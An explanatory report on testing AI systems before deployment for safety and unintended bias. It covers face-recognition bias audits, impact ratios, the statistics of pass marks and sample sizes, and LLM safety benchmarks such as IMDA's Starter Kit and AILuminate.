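# Testing AI systems before deployment to show that they are safe and free of unintended bias

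## Why evidence is demanded, and what "safe" and "unintended bias" mean

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system before deployment means running it on chosen inputs and scoring its outputs before it is used on real customers, patients or job applicants. Engineers do this to find faults while they can still repair them. Companies also do it to produce evidence for others. A hospital or bank considering buying the system wants evidence that it will not hurt anyone or treat one group of people worse than another, and regulators and courts may later want the same evidence. This is harder to produce than a list of faults, because it has to show how much the system is still likely to fail.

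The developer of an AI system is the organisation that builds it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on customers, patients, applicants or staff. One company can be both. The model is the trained network, and the system is the complete product around it, including its instructions, data sources, filters and human reviewers. A bank's customer-service chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it may also be part of many other products that behave quite differently. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, testing specialists in the UK government ask public bodies to evaluate the model and, separately, to test the whole system, including its data flows and user interfaces.

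### What a buyer cannot see

Unlike hand-written software, a trained model has no rules that a reviewer can read. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that developers train a face recognition network by showing it pairs of photographs and adjusting its parameters slightly each time, so that two pictures of the same person score as more alike and pictures of different people as less alike. Most current public systems contain tens of millions of these parameters. Reading them all would not show a reviewer how the system will handle a given photograph, and buyers rarely get them. Commercial vendors also disclose little about how their products work or what data they used to train them.

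Burrows (2026) warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI hiring tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

A developer knows more about its system than the buyer does, and also wants to make the sale. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a complaint against IntelliVision, a Californian seller of face-recognition software for home security systems. The company had advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on millions of faces, and had "zero gender or racial bias". A household using the software could not have checked these claims.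 The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 different people. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, added that the software did not rank among the hundred best algorithms in the US government's tests. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

Such a buyer lacks justified trust, the term the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology uses in *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) for trust based on reliable evidence. The department says that earning this trust involves measuring how a system performs, evaluating the measurements against an agreed standard, and communicating the findings. A company can measure performance honestly and still mislead by reporting a single average for everybody.

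### Gender Shades and the tests that followed

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the standard example of outsiders finding something that sellers had not told their customers. It tested three face analysis products then on sale, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each labelled a photograph of a face "male" or "female". None of the vendors' documentation reported the product's score on any existing benchmark (a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring method), and Face++ expressly disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

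Existing benchmarks would not have helped much, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects in the two that the researchers examined. So they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which they chose for the share of women in parliament and the contrast in skin type. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the lower three as lighter and the upper three as darker. They labeled each person's gender based on names, titles and appearance. These skin type and gender labels served as the ground truth, the answers that testers treat as correct when they score a system's outputs.

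The products' error rates in the spring of 2017, in per cent, were as follows.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A vendor could truthfully have quoted the first column, an accuracy of 88% to 94%, even though darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the faces, accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. The overall figure also depends on the mix of people in the benchmark. In IJB-A, one of the older sets, only 4.4% of the subjects were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's product had been tested on a set with that mix and its error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

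Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that picture quality could not fully explain the gap. The European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits than the African ones, so they also checked the South African portraits alone, which were of comparable resolution and showed people of many skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They were more cautious about naming skin colour as the cause, because it may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

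A follow-up audit in August 2018 tested newer versions of the three products on the same faces. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The audit also tested products from two companies that the first study had not included. Amazon's mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and that of Kairos, a smaller firm, mislabelled 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Vendors could evidently narrow the gaps within months of their publication. It is less certain that the improvements held for other faces, because a vendor could have rebuilt the benchmark from its published description and tuned its product to it.

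Neither audit tested face recognition, although people have often cited the first one as if it had. Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and it uses different software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) made this point in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, and then tested face recognition itself for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ran 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers, and counted false positives, where the software treats two people as one, and false negatives, where it fails to connect two pictures of the same person. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred. However, the testers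 could not detect any difference in false positives in some developers' highly accurate search algorithms.

The gaps have persisted despite large gains in accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists, using NIST's figures from March 2025, reports that the best-performing algorithm produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, roughly one comparison in 50 against one in 15,000. That ratio compares two extreme groups, and ratios between small groups are noisy. The average for the ten best algorithms, about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, is a safer guide. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company told the federation that in practice he sees racial gaps of about 1.5 times. He may be right about his own customers, but his private remark is weaker evidence than NIST's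 figures, which are based on more than a billion comparisons of images that vendors cannot see.

### Safe for what?

The UK testing framework defines safety as a system's ability not to cause harm to life, property or the environment. No useful system would meet this definition literally, because anything that acts on people will sometimes act wrongly. A developer who calls a system safe can therefore only mean that it is safe enough for a particular use, and the claim has no definite meaning until the developer names that use.

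The same face recognition algorithm, with the same error rates, may be acceptable for unlocking a phone and indefensible at the border. On a phone, a false negative means the owner has to try again. In a search for passport fraud, as Grother and colleagues point out, a false positive can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation. Error rates also vary with the images being compared. The Federation of American Scientists describes a leading algorithm that missed about one correct match in 500 when it compared police mugshots, and about one in 30 when it compared pictures from a self-service kiosk with visa photographs. Britain's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) warns more generally, in *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), that AI systems may work well in a laboratory and fail in real conditions.

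The conditions in which a system is used include the people who use it. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to pick out suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted innocent customers and once searched an eleven-year-old girl. The federation traces these harms partly to bad matches and partly to the company's choices, which a test of the algorithm alone could not have covered. The choices it identifies include using poor photographs, training staff badly and preferring to place the cameras in neighbourhoods that were disproportionately non-white.

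The developer of a chatbot or other general-purpose system cannot list every use in advance, and some users will try to misuse it. Developers therefore supplement benchmarks with red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave badly to find faults before release. The UK framework gives the example of someone tricking a chatbot into revealing confidential information. It also calls for testing in proportion to the stakes, with far less for a tool that corrects typing errors than for one that diagnoses illness.

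### Bias that nobody intended

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the distinction is useful outside employment too. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face harms one group more than others, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent.

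An investigator who suspects disparate treatment can look for evidence of intention in emails or in an instruction to the software. Unintended bias may leave no such evidence. One common cause, according to NIST's testers, is training a face-recognition algorithm on too few pictures of some group, so that the algorithm confuses members of that group with one another. In other cases, the system repeats an old pattern in its data. The advocacy group Free Press, in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, notes that in 2017 Amazon had to abandon a tool for screening CVs because it disproportionately rejected women. Even a developer's sincere statement that it never meant to disadvantage anyone tells a buyer almost nothing about whether the product does so. Finding out requires looking at the product's results for each group.

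The simplest comparison needs only a count. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of it that gets the favourable result, here 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group:

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

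The same ratio can reflect different gaps in selection rates. A tool that selects 5 men and 4 women out of the same 200 applicants also scores 0.8, though the gap has fallen from ten percentage points to one. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified. Burrows says the question in civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and a tool that picked men and women at random would have a good impact ratio without measuring anything. Other measures compare the mistakes a system makes about each group, but they need a ground truth, which is seldom available in hiring because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done the work.

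The rule's official standing is now in doubt. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. By October, a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Lawyers at Constangy, in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), expect liability for disparate impact to outlast the guidelines. Whatever the rule's legal status, its arithmetic still describes how a tool affected two groups of applicants.

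### The parts of a claim

A test result becomes a claim when someone offers it to someone else as a reason to rely on the system. A claim they can check has seven parts. NIST's running table of demographic differences, *FRTE Demographics*, supplies nearly all seven for face recognition.

| Part | What the claim must state | In NIST's table of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Exactly what the testers ran, with its settings | A named algorithm, its submission date and a fixed threshold for declaring a match |
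| Intended use | The task, the people and the conditions | Deciding whether two photographs show one person |
| Measure | What the testers counted | How often the algorithm matches two different people, for each group |
| Pass mark | The score the system had to reach, set before the test | None: NIST reports and ranks, and leaves the decision to others |
| Test data | Whose data, how many cases, how collected | High-quality frontal portraits, paired by sex, age group and region of birth |
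| Result | The figures, group by group | The best and worst rates, and the ratio between them |
| Limits | What the test did not cover | No surveillance footage; region of birth only approximates race |

Claims go wrong when any of these parts is missing. Vendors replace their products, as all three in Gender Shades did within seven months, so a score without a version may describe something no longer on sale. Settings matter just as much. The Federation of American Scientists recounts a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition service. When the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, ran the service, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to pictures of people accused of crimes. Amazon answered that the group had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%, and that the company recommended 99% for police work. Both sides had a point, because they were describing different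 configurations of the same product. A police force that never changed the default would have been using the configuration that produced the false matches.

A change in what is measured can also be easy to miss. After Gender Shades, IBM published its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The follow-up auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors had counted every answer. Neither figure was false, but the higher one is more relevant to a customer whose application needs an answer for every face.

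A claim that a system is safe or free of unintended bias needs evidence that someone set the pass mark before the test, because a developer who sets it after seeing the score can make any system pass. How high the pass mark should be is a separate question.

Regulators have begun to include parts of this list in binding orders. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from making claims about the accuracy or lack of bias of its face-recognition software without "competent and reliable testing", which means tests that qualified people have run objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record the dates, method and results of the tests, the source and number of the images and of the people in them, and any demographic information it collected. It must also keep anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results". The order doesn't set a pass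 mark or require a stated use, so a well-documented test of the wrong task could still satisfy it.

### How "free of bias" shrinks

IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias" contained none of the seven parts. A more careful seller who tried to defend the same words with tests would first have difficulty choosing a measure. On American mugshots, Grother and colleagues found the lowest false negative rates in white and African American faces, so a seller who counted only missed matches, and compared only those two groups, could report no disadvantage for African Americans. On similar images, false positives, which can lead police to interview an innocent person, were higher for African Americans.

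The results also depend on the data. With the poorer photographs taken at border crossings, false negatives were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The choice of groups to compare also affects what a test finds. American Indians had the highest false positive rates on the police images, which a comparison of Black and white faces would have missed. Several algorithms from China reversed the usual pattern for East Asian faces, so a finding about one vendor's product does not carry over to another's.

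The meaning of "bias" is disputed. Ferguson voted for the complaint against IntelliVision but declined to define an unbiased system as one with equal error rates. He wrote that one could instead ask what the developers intended, how diligently they tried to avoid artificial disparities, or whether a disparity reflects some underlying reality. Because the word is ambiguous, he put the burden on the seller, which must say so if it has a particular definition in mind and otherwise must be able to support every reasonable reading of its words. That reasoning comes from the law of deceptive advertising and does not depend on disparate impact, a theory that the FTC said in August 2026 it would no longer pursue, according to Free Press.

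A seller in IntelliVision's position that had run proper tests could claim, for example, that version 4 of its software, at a stated threshold, wrongly matched women no more than 1.2 times as often as men in comparisons of passport-style portraits of adults from five named regions. The claim would not cover children, doorbell cameras at night, or version 5.

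## Pass marks and how many tests are enough

To show that a system is safe enough, a developer first has to decide how many failures are tolerable, which depends on the harm a failure would do. The developer must then run enough test cases to show that the system stays within that limit, and can mostly calculate how many that takes.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives advice on pass marks and the number of tests in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of network behind chatbots. The voluntary guidelines cover applications that companies build on these models, for example to answer customers' questions or summarise documents. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, after a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real products.

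The Starter Kit covers five risks: false or invented answers, bias in decision making, undesirable content such as hate speech, leaks of sensitive data, and adversarial prompts, which attackers write to override an application's safeguards. The May 2025 draft listed all of these except bias, according to the announcement on PR Newswire.

Testing then has three steps. First, the developer chooses the risks that matter for its application and sets a pass mark for each. Next, it tests the application's answers, and then components such as the filters that screen them. Finally, it compares the results with the marks and reads through the failures. IMDA wants developers to set the marks before testing, both to stop them from changing the marks later and to make them decide explicitly what they would accept.

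Developers may still adjust a pass mark afterwards. They should tighten it if the failures are worse than expected, and may loosen it if, for example, a later safeguard would catch the errors. IMDA asks them to document the evidence for any change. Since the developer judges its own reasons, a buyer should ask to see both the original mark and the final one.

### Absolute limits and comparisons

No single pass mark suits every application. For the gravest harms, IMDA recommends absolute limits, which it calls "hard-gates". An application should give no unsafe answers to test prompts about self-harm, terrorism or the sexual exploitation of children, and the developer should keep fixing and retesting it until it gives none. IMDA acknowledges that passing shows only that the developer has dealt with the known problems in the test, and that the application may still fail in unusual cases.

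When there is no obvious absolute limit, a developer can require the application to do at least as well as something else. If it replaces human work, the natural comparison is with the people who did that work. The developer can also compare it with similar products, its previous version, or the base model it is built on. An application can be less safe than its base model. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cites several studies in which models became less safe after further training on harmless data, being connected to a document search, or small changes to their standing instructions.

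The Australian government's testing standard similarly advises its agencies to compare an AI system with a reference, such as manual processing or an earlier version, when they cannot fully specify the right output (*Statement 26*).

A comparative limit allows the faults of whatever the developer compares against. If a company's recruiters used to reject qualified women, a screening tool that does no better will pass. Small differences between products may also be due to chance. *Responsible AI Bench*, a ranking of models by Singapore's Government Technology Agency, includes a test of 50 hostile prompts in each of four settings. Models that decline or redirect at least 88% of the prompts are in the top third, and those at 84% or less are in the bottom third. Even if all 200 answers counted as independent tests, chance alone could easily move a score by five points, which is more than the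 four-point gap between the top and bottom thirds.

### What a mark of 95% permits

Development teams in Singapore's government can test their AI applications with GovTech's *Litmus*, which by default passes an application if 95% of its answers are safe. The service offers 1,600 prompts, according to IMDA, in categories such as security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content. An application could give unsafe answers to 80 of these prompts and still pass. GovTech still labels the service a proof of concept.

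This tolerance exists because the prompts are meant to provoke bad answers, and no application can resist every inventive attack. Most members of the public who use a government chatbot are not trying to break it. However, a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, calls for investigation whatever the overall score. Without this rule, the pass mark would mean little, because 80 clumsy political remarks would give the same 95% score as 80 dangerous medical recommendations.

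Chance can decide whether a system passes when its true score is close to the pass mark. Suppose a chatbot would give unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts Litmus might have included. On a random selection of 1,600, it would pass about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, testers could see no more than about 65 unsafe answers. A developer can build a margin for chance into the pass mark in advance, and a buyer who sees a score of 95.1% against a mark of 95% should know that the score lacks this margin.

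### What a clean result proves

A system that passes every test has not shown that it never fails. Suppose that it fails in a share *p* of cases and that testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that a single test goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a high enough failure rate, a clean result would be very unlikely. To find the rate at which it would happen only one time in twenty, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

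*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

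| Tests, all passed | Failure rate may still be as high as | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 1,900 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to expose a common fault but far too few to show that a grave failure is rare. An application that clears a hard gate with 50 prompts might still fail on 6% of similar ones. A clean score on all 1,600 Litmus prompts would be much better evidence, but the application could still fail roughly 1,900 times in a million uses.

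A footnote in the Starter Kit wrongly gives roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. The formula above, with 0.0001 in place of 0.05, gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate is only 63%. A developer who relied on the footnote would put far too much confidence in a test that found no failures.

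Readers can also easily mistake "95% confidence" for a 95% probability that the system is safe. How much a clean result should change someone's mind depends on which failure rates they thought possible beforehand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one of which fails half as often as the other, on a test of 520 prompts. If the worse system fails once in 100 cases, the better one is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result. If the worse system fails once in 1,000 cases, the better one is only 1.3 times as likely to do so, so when failures are this rare, a clean result barely helps to tell the two systems apart.

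### The same sum for driverless cars

The best-known application of this formula is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far these cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

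Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a fatal crash. By the 3/*n* rule, that record was compatible with up to about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. The cars may well have been much safer than that, but 1.3 million miles was too few to show it.

The figure of 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. More common harms are easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the cars could show that they do no worse by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months.

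A larger fleet would shorten the wait. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But putting 10,000 cars on public roads is close to releasing the product, so most evidence about rare crashes has to come from driving records collected after release.

Some safety engineers object that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a member of a group that reworked the problem, argues that nobody would develop an autonomous vehicle without taking many precautions, and that these justify some confidence before it drives a mile. Test miles then add to that confidence. This reasoning is more realistic, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends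 heavily on the initial confidence, which the developer must justify by other means.

Running a prompt costs less than driving a test mile, so a chatbot developer can run many more tests. But showing that a failure is ten times rarer still takes ten times as many tests. Kaur calculates that if the worse of the two hypothetical systems fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot even double the odds that the system tested is the safer one. For catastrophes rarer than that, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger question sets.

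### When the tests do not resemble real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes testers draw their cases at random from the situations the system will face in use, and each case is independent of the others. Few tests of language models satisfy either condition. The Litmus prompts, for instance, are deliberately provocative, so the figure of 1,900 failures applies to a million messages like them, and a million messages from ordinary users would probably cause fewer.

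Gaps in the test set make a system look safer than it is. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users write in a language that the tests omit, and that the chatbot gives unsafe answers to a tenth of their messages. It could pass all 1,600 tests and still fail 2,000 times in a million uses, which is above the upper limit calculated from those tests. More prompts in the languages already covered would lower the calculated limit without preventing any of those failures.

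Similar test cases also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. A developer who writes 100 scenarios and words each one in 16 ways has 1,600 prompts. But if the system handles every version of a scenario in the same way, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and if none fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.19%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on a reading test in which many questions referred to the same passage. The true margin of error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as unrelated, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions. IMDA suggests that developers who lack good data generate more cases by computer from a small initial set. That can widen coverage, but the extra cases should not count in full towards *n*.

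A developer may fix each failure and rerun the same prompts until all of them pass, as IMDA recommends for hard gates. It then has good reason to think that it has repaired those faults, but it can no longer apply the 3/*n* rule to the results, because it has fitted the system to the test. To apply the rule, it needs new prompts that it did not use in making the repairs. The Australian standard accordingly requires agencies to keep formal testing data separate from development data.

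The calculation also assumes that the scoring catches every failure. Many developers use another language model as the judge. If it detects only 80% of unsafe answers, the limit after 1,600 tests with no detected failures rises from 0.19% to about 0.23%. IMDA advises having human experts check a sample of the judge's decisions.

### Repeated runs and error bars

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 10% of the time, testers who run it three times will miss the problem 73% of the time. They would need about 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

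*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each of several models and found no failures in 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model. A small number of prompts accounted for most of the failures. Running each prompt three times finds prompts that fail nearly every time but can easily miss those that fail occasionally. For a hard gate, a developer should count a prompt as failed if any of its runs fails, because averaging would hide the failures the gate is meant to prevent.

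Repeating the same prompts can't replace testing a variety of them, though. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model using only 90 prompts. This measures precisely how the models behave on those 90 prompts but gives little evidence about others. The paper then multiplies each failure rate by an expected number of uses to estimate how many incidents a deployer would face. That estimate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. A deployer that counts only harmful answers could rank the two models differently from one that counts every useless answer.

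Miller shows that repeating a test brings quickly diminishing returns. The uncertainty in a score comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from the randomness of the answers, and repeated runs reduce only the latter. In his example, with questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking it four times reduces it by half. No number of repetitions in that example can reduce it by more than two-thirds. He also warns against making a model less random just to get steadier test scores, since that changes the behaviour under test. Testing at a less random setting is correct if the finished product will run at that setting.

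Miller, who works at Anthropic, wants developers to publish an error bar with every score. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A score of 95% on 1,600 prompts has a standard error of 0.54 percentage points, so its interval is about 93.9% to 96.1%. When two versions of a system answer the same questions, he recommends comparing them question by question, which removes some of the noise because both tend to do worse on the same questions.

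The usual interval is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked it on tens of thousands of simulated tests with known true scores. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, on which the usual formula is based.) With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a system answers every question correctly. A score of 20 out of 20 gives a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. For the same score, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 84% to 100%.

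The two methods give nearly the same answer for a test of 1,600 questions with a few dozen failures. But safety tests often end with few or no failures, and the usual formula is then misleading no matter how many questions the testers ask.

### How many people a bias test needs

Tests for bias face the same difficulty, with the added complication that they compare two uncertain figures. Take again the screening tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. To see whether chance could explain the gap, testers divide it by its standard error:

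√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) = 0.07

*z* = 0.10 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.4

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* exceeds 1.96, because a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. A value of 1.4 is not significant. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about 4 points in the women's favour to 24 points in the men's, so the data are consistent with anything from no bias to a very large one.

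A test of this size would usually miss a gap of ten points even if it were real. Its power, meaning its chance of finding a difference of a given size, is only about 30%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and the number of people they need in each group is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 384

The 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 people per group is a sensible target. Smaller gaps require many more people, and detecting a gap of 50% against 45% takes nearly 1,600 per group. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants, a tester needs records of about 7,800 applicants to obtain 390 from that minority.

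The impact ratio does not reflect any of this. It is 0.8 whether the tool selected 4 women out of 10 or 400 out of 1,000, although the smaller result could easily be due to chance and the larger one almost certainly is not. To judge the ratio, readers also need to know how many people it is based on.

Testing many groups creates the opposite risk of seeing bias where there is none. Each comparison at the usual threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 independent comparisons of an unbiased tool have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a gap then counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.25% of the time, and finding a ten-point gap takes about 730 people per group instead of 390.

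This correction protects a developer from false accusations of bias, but it can also help a developer avoid finding real bias. A seller that splits a small sample into many groups and applies the correction will rarely report a significant difference, even if its product is biased. For a test before release, a better approach is to check every suspicious gap on fresh data, where only the few suspected groups need testing. This costs more, but an unnecessary second test does much less harm than a biased product.

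### Showing that two groups fare alike

A bias test that finds no significant difference does not show that the system treats both groups equally. The test of 100 men and 100 women found no significant difference, but its data were compatible with a gap of 24 points.

The same mistake is possible with safety. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found six safety failures in 72 cases when the model followed an added policy and one in 72 when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval ran from 0.6 percentage points in the policy's favour to 15.7 against it. *PresenceBench* rightly claims neither that the policy did harm nor that it was safe. A company under pressure to release might have written that testing found no significant effect on safety, which would have been true but misleading.

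To show that two groups' selection rates are equal or nearly equal, testers need an equivalence test. They decide how large a difference would be too small to matter, for example five percentage points, and then calculate a confidence interval for the true difference, conventionally at the 90% level. The system passes only if the whole interval lies between minus five and plus five points. If a system selected exactly 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the interval would still extend more than 11 points each way, so the system would not pass. If the true selection rates are both 50%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,700 people per group.

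Often a developer only needs to show that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, which means ruling out that it is worse by more than a small margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Kalra and Paddock mention it as a way to reduce the test mileage for driverless cars, if the public accepted cars that might be slightly worse than human drivers and developers expected them to be better. It also suits IMDA's comparisons with a base model or an earlier version.

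Someone has to decide what margin is acceptable for the job or loan in question, because statistics cannot determine it. For example, a difference of five points around a selection rate of 50% is an impact ratio of about 0.9. Like any other pass mark, the margin means little if the developer chooses it after seeing the data. Testing fewer people improves a developer's chances of a reassuring result in an ordinary test for bias, but it makes an equivalence test harder to pass.

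## Safety tests: fixed question sets and deliberate attacks

Chatbot developers test safety mainly by scoring the system's answers to a fixed set of questions or by having people attack it, which is called red teaming. Buyers can compare products by their scores on a fixed question set. Red teaming can expose faults that no question set covers, but it doesn't show how often the system will fail.

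AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit association MLCommons, is a well-documented question set. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large group of volunteers and contractors built the first version with help from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to IMDA, the agency behind the Starter Kit. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the working group also includes people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the benchmark grades.

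### Choosing the hazards and writing the questions

The group first had to decide which harms to test for. It settled on twelve.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; chemical, biological and other indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; hate; defamation; breaches of privacy; breaches of intellectual property |
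| Dependent on context | Sexual content; specialised advice on elections, money, health and law |

A company can leave out any hazard in the last group that doesn't matter for its product. AILuminate doesn't cover bias at all, so a good grade is no evidence about discrimination. MLCommons explains that this version scores single answers, and that bias is among the hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions to appear.

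For each hazard, a written standard defines which answers are unacceptable. A chatbot may describe a violent crime, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. A character in a story may say things that the chatbot may not say to a user directly.

These definitions affect the results as much as the questions do. For specialised advice, scorers under the standard check only whether an answer contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, not whether the advice is accurate. A chatbot can therefore pass if it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine but tells the user to consult a doctor, and it fails if it gives the correct dose without a warning. A hospital would be wrong to treat a high grade in this category as proof that a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

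Three contractors then wrote 24,000 prompts in English, 2,000 for each hazard. Some imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright, and others imitate a user who knows a little about how safeguards work. None imitate an expert attacker. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, across four languages.

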